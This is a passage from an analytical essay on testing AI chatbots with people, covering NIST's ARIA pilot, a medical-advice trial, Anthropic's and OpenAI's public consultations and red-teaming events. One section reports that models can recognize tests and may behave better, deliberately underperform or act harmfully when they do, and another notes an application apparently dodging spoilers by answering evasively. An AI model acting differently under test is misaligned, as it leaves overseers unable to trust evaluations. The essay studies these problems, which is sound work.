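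NIST required every application in its pilot to have a fixed starting state that it could return to throughout testing. Applications could adapt to a user only within a single session. This makes the results easier to interpret, but many public chatbots remember their users and change without notice.

### Three tests of the same applications

The pilot also shows how much a verdict can depend on the method. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organizations submitted seven applications. Each application performed one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without spoilers, planning meals around a person's diet, and planning trips.

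NIST tested each application at three levels. In model testing, usually a single engineer ran a short script of fixed prompts. In red teaming, testers tried to break the application's guardrails, the rules on what it may tell a user. In field testing, ordinary users followed a general instruction, such as to plan a meal that suited their diet. Annotators then judged conversations from all three levels, and the red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires.

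NIST (2025) published example scores for one application per task. They run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means a greater risk that the application is not valid and reliable.

| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV application | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications because each had a different task, but the three scores for one application are supposed to describe the same thing. The meal planner looked worst with fixed prompts and best with ordinary users, and the reverse was true of the TV application. An application's overall score is the highest of its three, so the two applications' overall scores came from different methods.

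In *Branching Out*, Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) suggest three possible reasons for the meal planner's scores. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle automated prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals.

The first reason can explain only part of the difference. Annotators also read the field testers' conversations and scored them 3.56, much lower than the 6.30 they gave the scripted ones. The field testers' own answers produced a score of 2.03, so the testers probably did overlook or forgive some faults, but the application also seems to have behaved better with them.

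The script makes the other two reasons plausible. Seven of its eight prompts were about making hamburgers and hot dogs for July 4th, with conditions such as a nut allergy, celiac disease or a $50 budget. Some began with phrases like "Actually, this is what I meant", regardless of what the application had just replied. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* includes an example of a meal planner's reply that consists almost entirely of questions about the user's diet, ingredients and time. A person can answer those questions, but the next prompt in a fixed script stays the same whatever the reply. If this application often replied that way, the script would have made it look much less useful than it was.

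The TV script had the opposite weakness. Its three prompts were all about *Friends*, a series that ended in 2004, so the answers were unlikely to be out of date. Field testers could ask about any series. The annotators' score for out-of-date information was 2.17 with the script and 4.11 with field testers.

However, most of the TV application's high risk score with ordinary users came from problems other than spoilers. The field testers' risk score was 0 on the questionnaire item about whether the application had revealed spoilers, but 5.00 each for unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying answers. The application may have avoided spoilers by refusing to say much, which would be a fault, but not the one a reader might expect from a risk score.

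The way NIST combined the answers also affected the result. It summarized the field testers' five questionnaire scores for the TV application (5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0) by their median, 5.00, rather than their mean, 3.33. With the mean, the score for ordinary users would have been about 3.46, slightly below the red teamers' 3.55.

A fairer comparison uses only the five questions that annotators answered at every level. On those, the meal planner averages 6.30 with fixed prompts, 3.41 with red teamers and 2.84 with ordinary users. The TV application averages 2.29, 3.74 and 2.88. Switching from fixed prompts to ordinary users still lowers the meal planner's score and raises the TV application's, but the rise is much smaller than in the published totals.

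The annotators' judgments changed during the pilot too. NIST trained them, gave them a written scheme, used their feedback to refine the process and added a second level of review. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. They judged, among other things, whether the application had violated a guardrail by releasing forbidden content or withholding permitted content. Before calibration, the step meant to make their judgments consistent, they found violations in 185 of 630 definite judgments, or 29%, and could not tell in another 111 cases. After calibration, they found violations in 49 of 267 judgments, or 18%. Unless the calibrated judgments happened to cover conversations with fewer violations, a good part of that drop came from how annotators applied the rule.

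The scores drew on small samples of 196 annotated sessions and questionnaires from 51 red teamers and 19 field testers. Greenberg and colleagues give no margins of error and say the results should not be used to rank models. NIST has said later field testing may involve several thousand people over multiple sessions.

The pilot is good evidence that people and scripts can produce different verdicts on the same application. It can't show what a workshop would have concluded, because each session paired one tester with one application and the testers did not deliberate or discuss what they had seen. A group might have worked out that the TV application's answers were evasive, or its members might have persuaded one another to worry about spoilers.

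### A medical trial with 1,298 people

A system's output is only the first step toward any benefit or harm. Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* that evaluators also need to know whether people see the output, how they understand it and what they do next. A randomized trial of medical advice shows how much can go wrong in those later steps.

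Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten descriptions of a patient with symptoms and agreed on the best course of action for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could be relevant. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search. Each person read one or two descriptions, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses.

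When given the descriptions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%. People without an assigned model chose the right course of action about as often as those with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

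The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with people, well below their rate with the full description. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16, the person's first message left out information the model needed. Many people also failed to use a correct suggestion when they got one. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and people were not much better than chance at picking the right ones.

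The models could also be inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The researchers tested each model on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of the people who had used them. In several cases, a model answered more than 80% of the benchmark questions correctly while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. MedQA may measure medical knowledge quite well, but it doesn't test whether a model can get the relevant facts out of a worried person and make its advice clear.

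Simulated users were not much better as a guide. When the researchers had GPT-4o play the patient in 300 conversations, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. The simulated patients also varied too little, choosing the right course of action either every time or never for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and medical case. How often they named a relevant condition on a particular case was unrelated to how often real people did. These results are a reason for caution about ImpactBench and other evaluations that rely on simulated conversations.

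The participants were not ill, so they felt none of the fear or urgency of a real emergency. The models date from 2024, and newer ones do better on exams. eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that Gemini scored 97.4% on US medical licensing questions. But the older models already named a relevant condition in nearly every case when tested alone, so more knowledge would not necessarily help their users. A model that asked better follow-up questions might help them, but testing this would require another trial with people.

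The trial strongly supports testing chatbots with ordinary people before relying on benchmarks, but it supports workshops less, because the participants worked alone and nobody compared their results with a group's. A workshop could probably have revealed that people leave out symptoms, since the researchers found this by reading just 30 conversations. Without a doctor present, however, workshop participants might not have realized that the advice was wrong. One person in the trial trusted a model because "the AI seemed pretty confident". A workshop would also have needed a comparison group to show that people did at least as well without the models.

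### When a model recognizes a test

Models may also behave differently during a test if they can tell it from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that recognizes a test might behave better than usual, deliberately perform worse, or do something harmful because it concludes that the situation isn't real. In each case, the result would be a poor guide to how the model behaves in deployment.

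*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The researchers showed the models 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions about whether each one came from a test. They scored the answers using AUROC, which is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

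These figures show how well models recognize a test when asked, not whether they notice one unprompted and act on it. Some evidence suggests that they do act on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues, who altered a model's internal activity and made its behavior in tests more like its behavior in deployment. It also describes an outside evaluator that declined to judge a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable.

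Supporters could plausibly argue that workshop conversations look more natural to a model than benchmark questions do, but nobody appears to have tested this. The real conversations in the study by Li and colleagues came from public chat collections and coding sessions, not workshops.

The questions put to the models suggest that a model could take a workshop conversation for either real use or a test. One question is whether a conversation has spontaneous phrasing, an informal tone and follow-ups that react to the replies. Workshop conversations would often have all of these, unlike most benchmark questions. Another is whether someone seems to have constructed the interaction to see how the model would respond. Participants do this when they pretend to be distressed or try to provoke a fault. The model can't see the facilitator, but it may be able to infer from what people type that there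 is one.

Organizers could check fairly easily how test-like their workshop conversations seem, because Li and colleagues have released their tool and it accepts new transcripts. They would need to compare the workshop conversations with ordinary ones involving the same model, because even among real conversations, the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11% of the variation in how test-like the transcripts seemed.

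### When a finding is likely to transfer

Safety researchers have a similar problem with self-driving cars, which may have a good record only on certain roads and in certain weather. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, argue that such conditions are part of the claim and that any broader conclusion needs more evidence. On this view, the invented workshop's report should begin with something like "24 volunteers, most of them pretending to be upset, found the April version of the chatbot too quick to agree". The organizers could then explain why they expect the finding to hold for other people and later versions.

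Knowing why a result occurred is one good reason to expect it to carry over to real use. In the medical trial, people left out symptoms partly because they didn't know which ones mattered, and that is probably just as true of patients at home. If a workshop found that the chatbot agreed more readily when it had a memory profile of the user, as Jain and colleagues found for several models, then regular users with memory switched on would probably have the same problem. Nobody knows for certain why the meal planner did so badly with fixed prompts, so it is much harder to predict which of its three scores would match its customers' experience.

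A finding is also more likely to carry over to real use if very different participants report it. If tables of teenagers, nurses and retired people all find the chatbot too agreeable, the finding is less likely to depend on how one kind of person writes. If only the teenagers find this, they may well be right, but the report should limit the claim to teenagers until someone has checked further.

The organizers should reproduce the finding on the current version before describing it in the present tense. Resending saved messages is the easiest way to do this, but using a new group of participants is better. People adjust what they write to the replies they get, so an old message may no longer be what anyone would type at that point in the conversation.

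Agreement with usage data is probably the best support for a workshop finding, because the data come from real users. If participants complained that Claude gives in when they object, the complaint would be more credible because Anthropic's log analysis found twice as much sycophancy in conversations where users pushed back. Counts of complaints are weaker evidence because, as Lin and colleagues point out, a system with more users will produce more reported failures even if it is no less reliable. If complaints about flattery double while conversations triple, complaints per conversation have fallen by a third.

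The logs may also show almost none of the fault that the workshop found, because the fault is rare or because the classifier doesn't recognize it. To find out which, the organizers could ask the company to run its classifier on the workshop's transcripts, in which participants have already marked the replies they objected to.

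## How companies and public bodies have used the findings

A workshop changes an AI system only if someone with authority over the system acts on the group's conclusions. To trace that influence, outsiders need to know both what the group concluded and what the decision-maker changed in response. Companies and public bodies often publish only one of these, and even a well-documented change might have happened without the workshop.

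### Anthropic's meetings with religious thinkers

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah began asking thinkers from different faiths for advice on giving Claude a moral character. The Salt Lake Tribune's *Religious scholars met with Anthropic. What they heard stunned them* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, describes the confidential meetings that followed. At the end of March 2026, about 15 Christian leaders from churches, universities and business spent two days with the company. They discussed how Claude should respond to people who are grieving or at risk, and whether an AI could be a "child of God", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic seeks advice from Christian leaders on Claude's moral and spiritual behavior*. In Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI*, attendees say the aim was to refine Claude's constitution, the written principles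 Anthropic uses to train it.

Anthropic found some of its guests through personal contacts. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at a Santa Clara University center, was invited through a friend of a friend after the company asked for names. By late April the guests also included Jews, Hindus, Sikhs and Mormons. By May 19, Anthropic had consulted scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships for people building AI, counts more than a dozen gatherings.

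These groups mostly gave advice on what Claude should be like, and participants' published accounts describe much more discussion than testing. In Religion News Service's *I went to Anthropic's ethics gathering* (2026), the venture capitalist Jenna Nicholas recalls a participant who had once told Claude to take all the time it needed. Claude had answered with something close to gratitude, and the others went quiet when they heard this. The reply proves that Claude can write such a sentence, but it doesn't prove that Claude enjoys rest.

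Anthropic was also trying to persuade its guests. The New York Times reporter interviewed Olah and 20 of the thinkers involved, and found that the company held the meetings both to learn how it might apply old moral wisdom to its models and to raise the possibility that AI could be conscious. Many of the guests arrived skeptical about AI feelings and left ready to take the question seriously. Good arguments may have changed their minds, but because the organizers were pressing the case, the guests' later opinions are weak independent support for AI consciousness.

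### The reminder tool

One session had a result that was much easier to test. Discussion with scholars of neuroscience and character formation kept returning to the role other people play in moral development. A mentor can act as an external conscience, someone to turn to when pressured to go against one's own values. Anthropic's researchers wondered whether something similar would help a model.

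Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes what they tried. They gave Claude a tool that it could call in the middle of a task and that returned a brief reminder of its own ethical commitments. Claude tended to call the tool just before it did something consequential, and often noted that it had a conflict of interest. When the researchers built the tool into Claude's decision loop, they saw "markedly lower rates of misaligned behavior" on several internal evaluations. (Misaligned behavior means actions that go against what the developers intend.)

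Building the tool into the loop was sensible. If calling it is optional, Claude may do so mainly when it was already going to behave well, and comparing tasks with and without a call would overstate the tool's effect. Still, Anthropic gave no rates and did not name the evaluations, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the effect was.

Anthropic also didn't know which part of the tool had helped. When Claude calls the tool, it pauses before acting and gets back text reminding it of its commitments. If the pause accounted for most of the benefit, the tool would still be useful, but the idea of an external conscience would be the wrong explanation for why it helped.

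A fairly simple experiment could separate the effect of pausing from the effect of the reminder. Researchers could run the same scenarios with no tool, with the full tool, and with a tool that returns a neutral sentence of the same length. Suppose Claude misbehaves in 20% of runs with no tool and 8% with the full one. If the neutral tool lowers the rate to 9%, nearly all the improvement comes from pausing. If it lowers the rate only to 17%, the reminder accounts for 9 of the 12 points. A fourth version could insert the commitments automatically, without a tool call, to test how well they work without a pause.

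Another possible explanation, which this design would not rule out, is that a message about ethics just before a tempting action makes Claude more likely to recognize that it is being tested. The researchers could check whether Claude mentions being tested more often when it has the tool.

In May, Anthropic said it planned to share more results soon. Its *Alignment Science Blog*, where its researchers post early findings, lists no report on the tool among its entries up to July 2026. A related entry, *Teaching Claude Why*, deals with how well safety training generalizes, not with reminders during a task.

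The session generated a hypothesis but did not test it. The scholars knew about people, and could suggest something worth trying without knowing how often, or in what circumstances, Claude misbehaves. The evidence that the tool works comes entirely from the evaluations. If those had shown no improvement, the scholars could still have been right about mentors and children. The size of the group hardly matters for this purpose, since an idea is equally easy to test however many people proposed it.

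Anthropic's account clearly links the experiment to a conversation, but the company is the only source for that link. Many participants signed agreements not to reveal its unpublished research, and nobody has published a list of the suggestions that produced no results. Anthropic's engineers might also have tried a reminder anyway. In May, the company said only that it hoped the conversations might inform the constitution. Green told Scientific American that everyone at his meeting was interested in listening, but that there was also a question of what to do with the information.

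### How public input changed OpenAI's rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's published set of rules for how its models should behave. In 2025, OpenAI compared these rules with the opinions of about 1,000 people in 19 countries and changed some of the wording as a result. Participants worked alone rather than in a workshop, but the process is easier to follow from start to finish than Anthropic's meetings.

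In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants each looked at 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. Without reading the Model Spec, they ranked four replies to each prompt, explained their ranking, and scored and wrote criteria for a good answer. OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies by applying the Model Spec.

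On average, people agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility and fairness. Disagreements were mostly about the limits of speech, such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories.

The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the Model Spec. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of replies, two unrelated rankings would agree half the time by chance. GPT-5 Thinking had also already learned from data on human preferences, and OpenAI thinks this probably affected how it interpreted the rules, so some of the agreement may reflect the model's training. The result would have been more convincing if OpenAI had also shown how much the model agreed with people without the rules.

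OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher wrote proposals after reading the participants' responses, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported each proposal. The researcher was slower but noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, for example, the researcher inferred that participants would want a reply to take account of an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

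OpenAI staff then reviewed the proposals, taking into account the company's safety policy and other changes already under way. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, describes the outcome. OpenAI clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. Participants had also supported more political content tailored to particular people, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It postponed a decision on erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

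Participants' influence can be traced, but it was greatest where they wanted something that already fitted OpenAI's principles. Both changes that OpenAI did not adopt would have loosened a restriction.

OpenAI's caution was reasonable, because participants had judged each reply in isolation. A person who ranks four replies to a request for an erotic story may not be thinking about how the same rule would affect children. OpenAI concluded that more consequential changes would need more deliberation and expert input, which is a good reason to add a workshop. In one, participants could have heard the company's concerns about political targeting, argued about them, and either changed their minds or explained why they were unconvinced. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so it can't be sure that the new wording reflects what they meant.

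A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), collected written criteria from the public for contested prompts and used them to score new replies. The scores predicted human rankings that the team had not used to develop the scoring. Johnson and colleagues' rubrics for cultural images lacked this check. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment.

### Two citizens' juries on explaining AI decisions

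In a citizens' jury, a small group chosen to resemble the wider population hears from experts over several days and answers a set question. In early 2019, two juries in England, each with 18 people, spent five days considering whether people should get an explanation when AI helps make a decision about them. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, was writing guidance on that subject with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

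Jurors considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, recruiting staff, and making a decision in the criminal justice system. For each use, they chose between three imaginary systems, the most accurate of which gave the least explanation. They generally preferred accuracy in the two medical cases, but thought explanation mattered at least as much in recruitment and criminal justice. They wanted explanations partly so that people could spot bias and learn how to do better next time.

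The regulator's interim report of June 2019 gave the importance of context as a main finding. One of the four principles in its final guidance of May 2020 is to consider the context in which an organization uses AI. The finding's influence is fairly easy to see by comparing the two documents, but it was not the only influence, because the regulator also held discussions with industry and consulted the public on a draft. The jurors' votes also had limits. For example, they could not exempt hospitals from explaining their decisions, because data protection law applies to hospitals too.

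Thirty-six people were enough for this purpose because they were making a value judgment about imaginary systems. They did not have to know how accurate real stroke software is or whether its explanations are true. A regulator would need tests of the software itself to find that out.

### Red teaming at CAMLIS and in Singapore

Public bodies have also organized events where people examine real systems. In October 2024, the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a US government partner held a red-teaming exercise at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and security. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, a short paper by the organizers, says they drew participants from the 30 highest scorers in NIST's earlier online exercise. Two teams tested models and applications from four owners, including a video generator. They tried to produce harmful results in six risk categories and judged how useful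 NIST's list of generative AI risks was as a guide.

An event like this can show whether a list of risks is clear enough for testers to use, but it is a poor guide to how often failures occur, because the organizers chose people who were unusually good at causing them.

Wired reported in August 2025 that the teams found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave and found some of NIST's risk categories too poorly defined to use. NIST had written a report on the exercise but not published it. The organizers call the results scientifically significant in their paper but give no figures. Owners of the tested systems may have fixed some of the faults privately, but other companies could not learn from those faults, and outsiders could not check whether the exercise led NIST to improve its categories.

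Singapore's exercise has a more visible outcome. In late 2024, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority worked with Humane Intelligence on a challenge, covering nine countries and languages, in which participants looked for cultural bias in AI models, some in person and some online. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, the results provided data for new tools such as benchmarks and identified subjects that the Singapore government is now pursuing.

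That is a good use of small groups. But the paper has one author from the Singapore agency and several from Humane Intelligence, so the organizers were assessing their own event. The paper doesn't identify any rule or product that changed because of the event.

For *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues interviewed 26 people and observed three public red-teaming events. They concluded that the events restrict the public to judging systems that companies have already built. For instance, a participant in the Singapore exercise could show that a model repeats an insulting stereotype, but the developer had already chosen the training data. Singh and colleagues still think the events help educate people about how AI can fail.

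### A deliberative poll on Colorado's AI law

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's national poll of October 2025 dealt with a policy, the Colorado Consumer AI Act, rather than the behavior of any system. The act regulates algorithms that predict outcomes and help make decisions about people. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing, as well as consumers' rights and companies' legal responsibilities. The act does not cover chatbots as such, so the results should not be used as evidence of what the public thinks about sycophancy, let alone of how sycophantic chatbots are.

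The poll had control groups of 273 people from across the United States and 67 from Colorado. Researchers can use these to separate the effect of deliberation from that of changes in the news, but the Colorado groups were small. If about half of each group supported a proposal, the margin of error on the difference between participants and controls would be about 18 percentage points for Colorado, which had 52 participants, and about 9 for the national groups. Both margins would be somewhat larger after accounting for how participants influenced each other.

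Colorado's legislature had already passed the act in 2024, so the poll could affect only later amendments or similar bills in other states. The lab's announcement mentions no promise by lawmakers to act on the results. To trace any influence, somebody would have to find the poll cited in a legislator's speech or a committee's papers, and even then the legislator might be citing it to support a view they already held.

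### What the EU code of practice requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets a much stricter standard for evidence. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic and OpenAI have done so. Its safety chapter covers only the most advanced models and focuses on severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of human control and harmful manipulation.

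Under that chapter, a company's evaluations of its model must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that flaws in the test's method don't explain the result. Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same inputs, methods and conditions.

The invented workshop would have trouble with all three. The briefing might have taught participants to look for flattery, most of them were only pretending to be upset, and the same 24 people could not repeat their conversations as if for the first time. Organizers could save the messages and resend them, which would make part of the result reproducible. But the evidence would then come from the repeated test, and the workshop would have supplied only the questions.

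The code does allow for workshops elsewhere. It requires companies to gather information from sources other than model testing, and lists community consultations and other participatory research, including research on how models affect vulnerable people, as possible methods. It also calls for some open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. A company could reasonably use a workshop for either purpose, but could not rely on it alone to conclude that a serious risk was acceptably low. A chatbot's tendency to agree too much might not count as one of the code's severe risks anyway, unless it amounted to harmful manipulation.

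### Consultation without power

Critics worry that companies use consultation to look accountable while keeping every decision for themselves. Carissa Véliz, an AI ethicist at Oxford, is not convinced that consulting religious thinkers makes Anthropic more accountable. She told Scientific American that judging such companies by their actions and the incentives in their business model may make more sense than working out whether executives mean what they say. She also worries that religious language about AI gives leaders more power to inspire obedience.

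Participants have mostly answered a different charge, that the company was insincere. Green rejects the term "ethics washing" and says religious thinkers would quickly have noticed if Anthropic were pretending. Brendan McGuire, a Catholic priest, and Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, told reporters that the company's interest was genuine. In Fortune's *Tech leaders want to use religion to teach AI right from wrong* (2026), Sullivan compares Anthropic's culture to that of a good college campus.

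Workshop participants are well placed to judge how seriously Anthropic's staff listened, but much less able to say what the company did afterward. Even a sincere company can ignore advice that would cost it money. Anthropic co-founder Christopher Olah accepted part of this argument in a speech at the Vatican, saying that every leading AI company, including his own, has incentives that can conflict with doing the right thing (*Address by Christopher Olah*, 2026).

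For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of them practitioners at AI companies. They found that companies involved the public in a piecemeal way that gave participants no power over decisions and had little lasting effect. Public participation was expensive, companies had no incentive to be open about it, and staff worried about exploiting people. The sample was small, and practice may have changed since the interviews, which took place around the release of ChatGPT.

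Groves and colleagues draw on work by Sloane and colleagues, who warn of "participation-washing" and distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. By this scheme, the CAMLIS exercise looks like work, because testers found faults for the systems' owners. Anthropic's meetings and OpenAI's survey look like consultation, although OpenAI gave reasons for some of its refusals. Participation as justice would roughly require that participants could overrule the organizer, and none of these exercises allowed that.

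Participants should not necessarily have had that power. Fifteen Christian leaders with a veto over Claude's constitution would have had no mandate from the Muslims, atheists and other Christians who use Claude. A company is also legally responsible for its product and may know about risks that participants can't see, as OpenAI did with political targeting. The objection that participants lacked power is strongest when a company cites a consultation as a reason to trust its product but won't say what it did with their advice.

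Organizers also choose the question. Webb Keane, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, told Fortune that treating religion as a source of moral rules favors scriptural traditions such as Christianity, Judaism and Islam. People in other traditions may think ritual or relationships matter more, so asking them for principles could misrepresent their beliefs. Anthropic says it does not want to align Claude with any one tradition and is more interested in how good character forms, which partly answers Keane.

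The Cosmos Institute objects that Anthropic asked its guests what Claude should become and gave much less attention to how Claude affects the people who use it. When the institute's essayist asked Jack Clark, another co-founder, whether Claude leaves people better able to think without it, Clark said that Anthropic had not measured this. Religious teachers may have good ideas about which abilities people should keep, but whether Claude weakens those abilities is a causal question that Anthropic would need a long randomized trial to settle.

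Organizers could answer much of the criticism by publishing a record like the one Mushkani proposes and giving a reason for every decision. They could also let participants add a statement if they thought the company had misunderstood them. These steps would give participants no formal power, but they would make it harder for a company to take credit for listening to advice it had dropped.

### The evidence that each decision needs

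How much evidence a decision needs depends largely on how much harm a mistake would do. One worrying chat log is enough to start investigating a complaint, because a company that finds nothing has lost only a few days of work. Delaying a launch is more disruptive, but the company can reverse the decision as soon as a quick test finds no problem. OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to block launches on qualitative signals if necessary is therefore easier to defend than a promise to cancel them.

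A written rule can last for years and affect people who never attended the workshop, so a small group's draft needs wider agreement before a company adopts it.

Certifying a chatbot as safe requires far more evidence than a small workshop can produce, because the certificate also covers conversations that testers did not see. Suppose a regulator wants 95% confidence that a dangerous reply occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 conversations. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 independent, representative conversations in which they find no dangerous replies. If the model they use to judge replies misses half of the dangerous ones, they would need about 600,000. A workshop could help to define what counts as a dangerous reply.

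Lawmakers who set a legal threshold, such as a maximum rate of sycophantic answers to people in distress, have to decide how much harm is tolerable. They need evidence that crossing the threshold causes harm, and a measure that independent laboratories can repeat. Without such a measure, companies could meet the limit by choosing a lenient grader.

| Decision | What a workshop can contribute | What else the decision needs |
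|---|---|---|
| Investigate a possible fault | A logged example, or a concern that several people share | Nothing more to begin; the investigation should then look for the cause and the frequency |
| Write a rule for acceptable behavior | Reasons, difficult cases and draft wording | Agreement from a broader sample of those affected, and a check that different people apply the rule alike |
| Delay a launch | A serious fault in the version awaiting release, or unease among experienced testers | A quick test of that version, and a stated result that would end the delay |
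| Certify a system as safe | Types of failure that the tests should cover | A large representative sample, graders with known error rates, trials with users, outside replication, and new tests after updates |
| Set a legal threshold | Considered judgments about how much harm people would tolerate | Causal evidence of harm, a measure that other laboratories can reproduce, and a decision by a body with legal authority |
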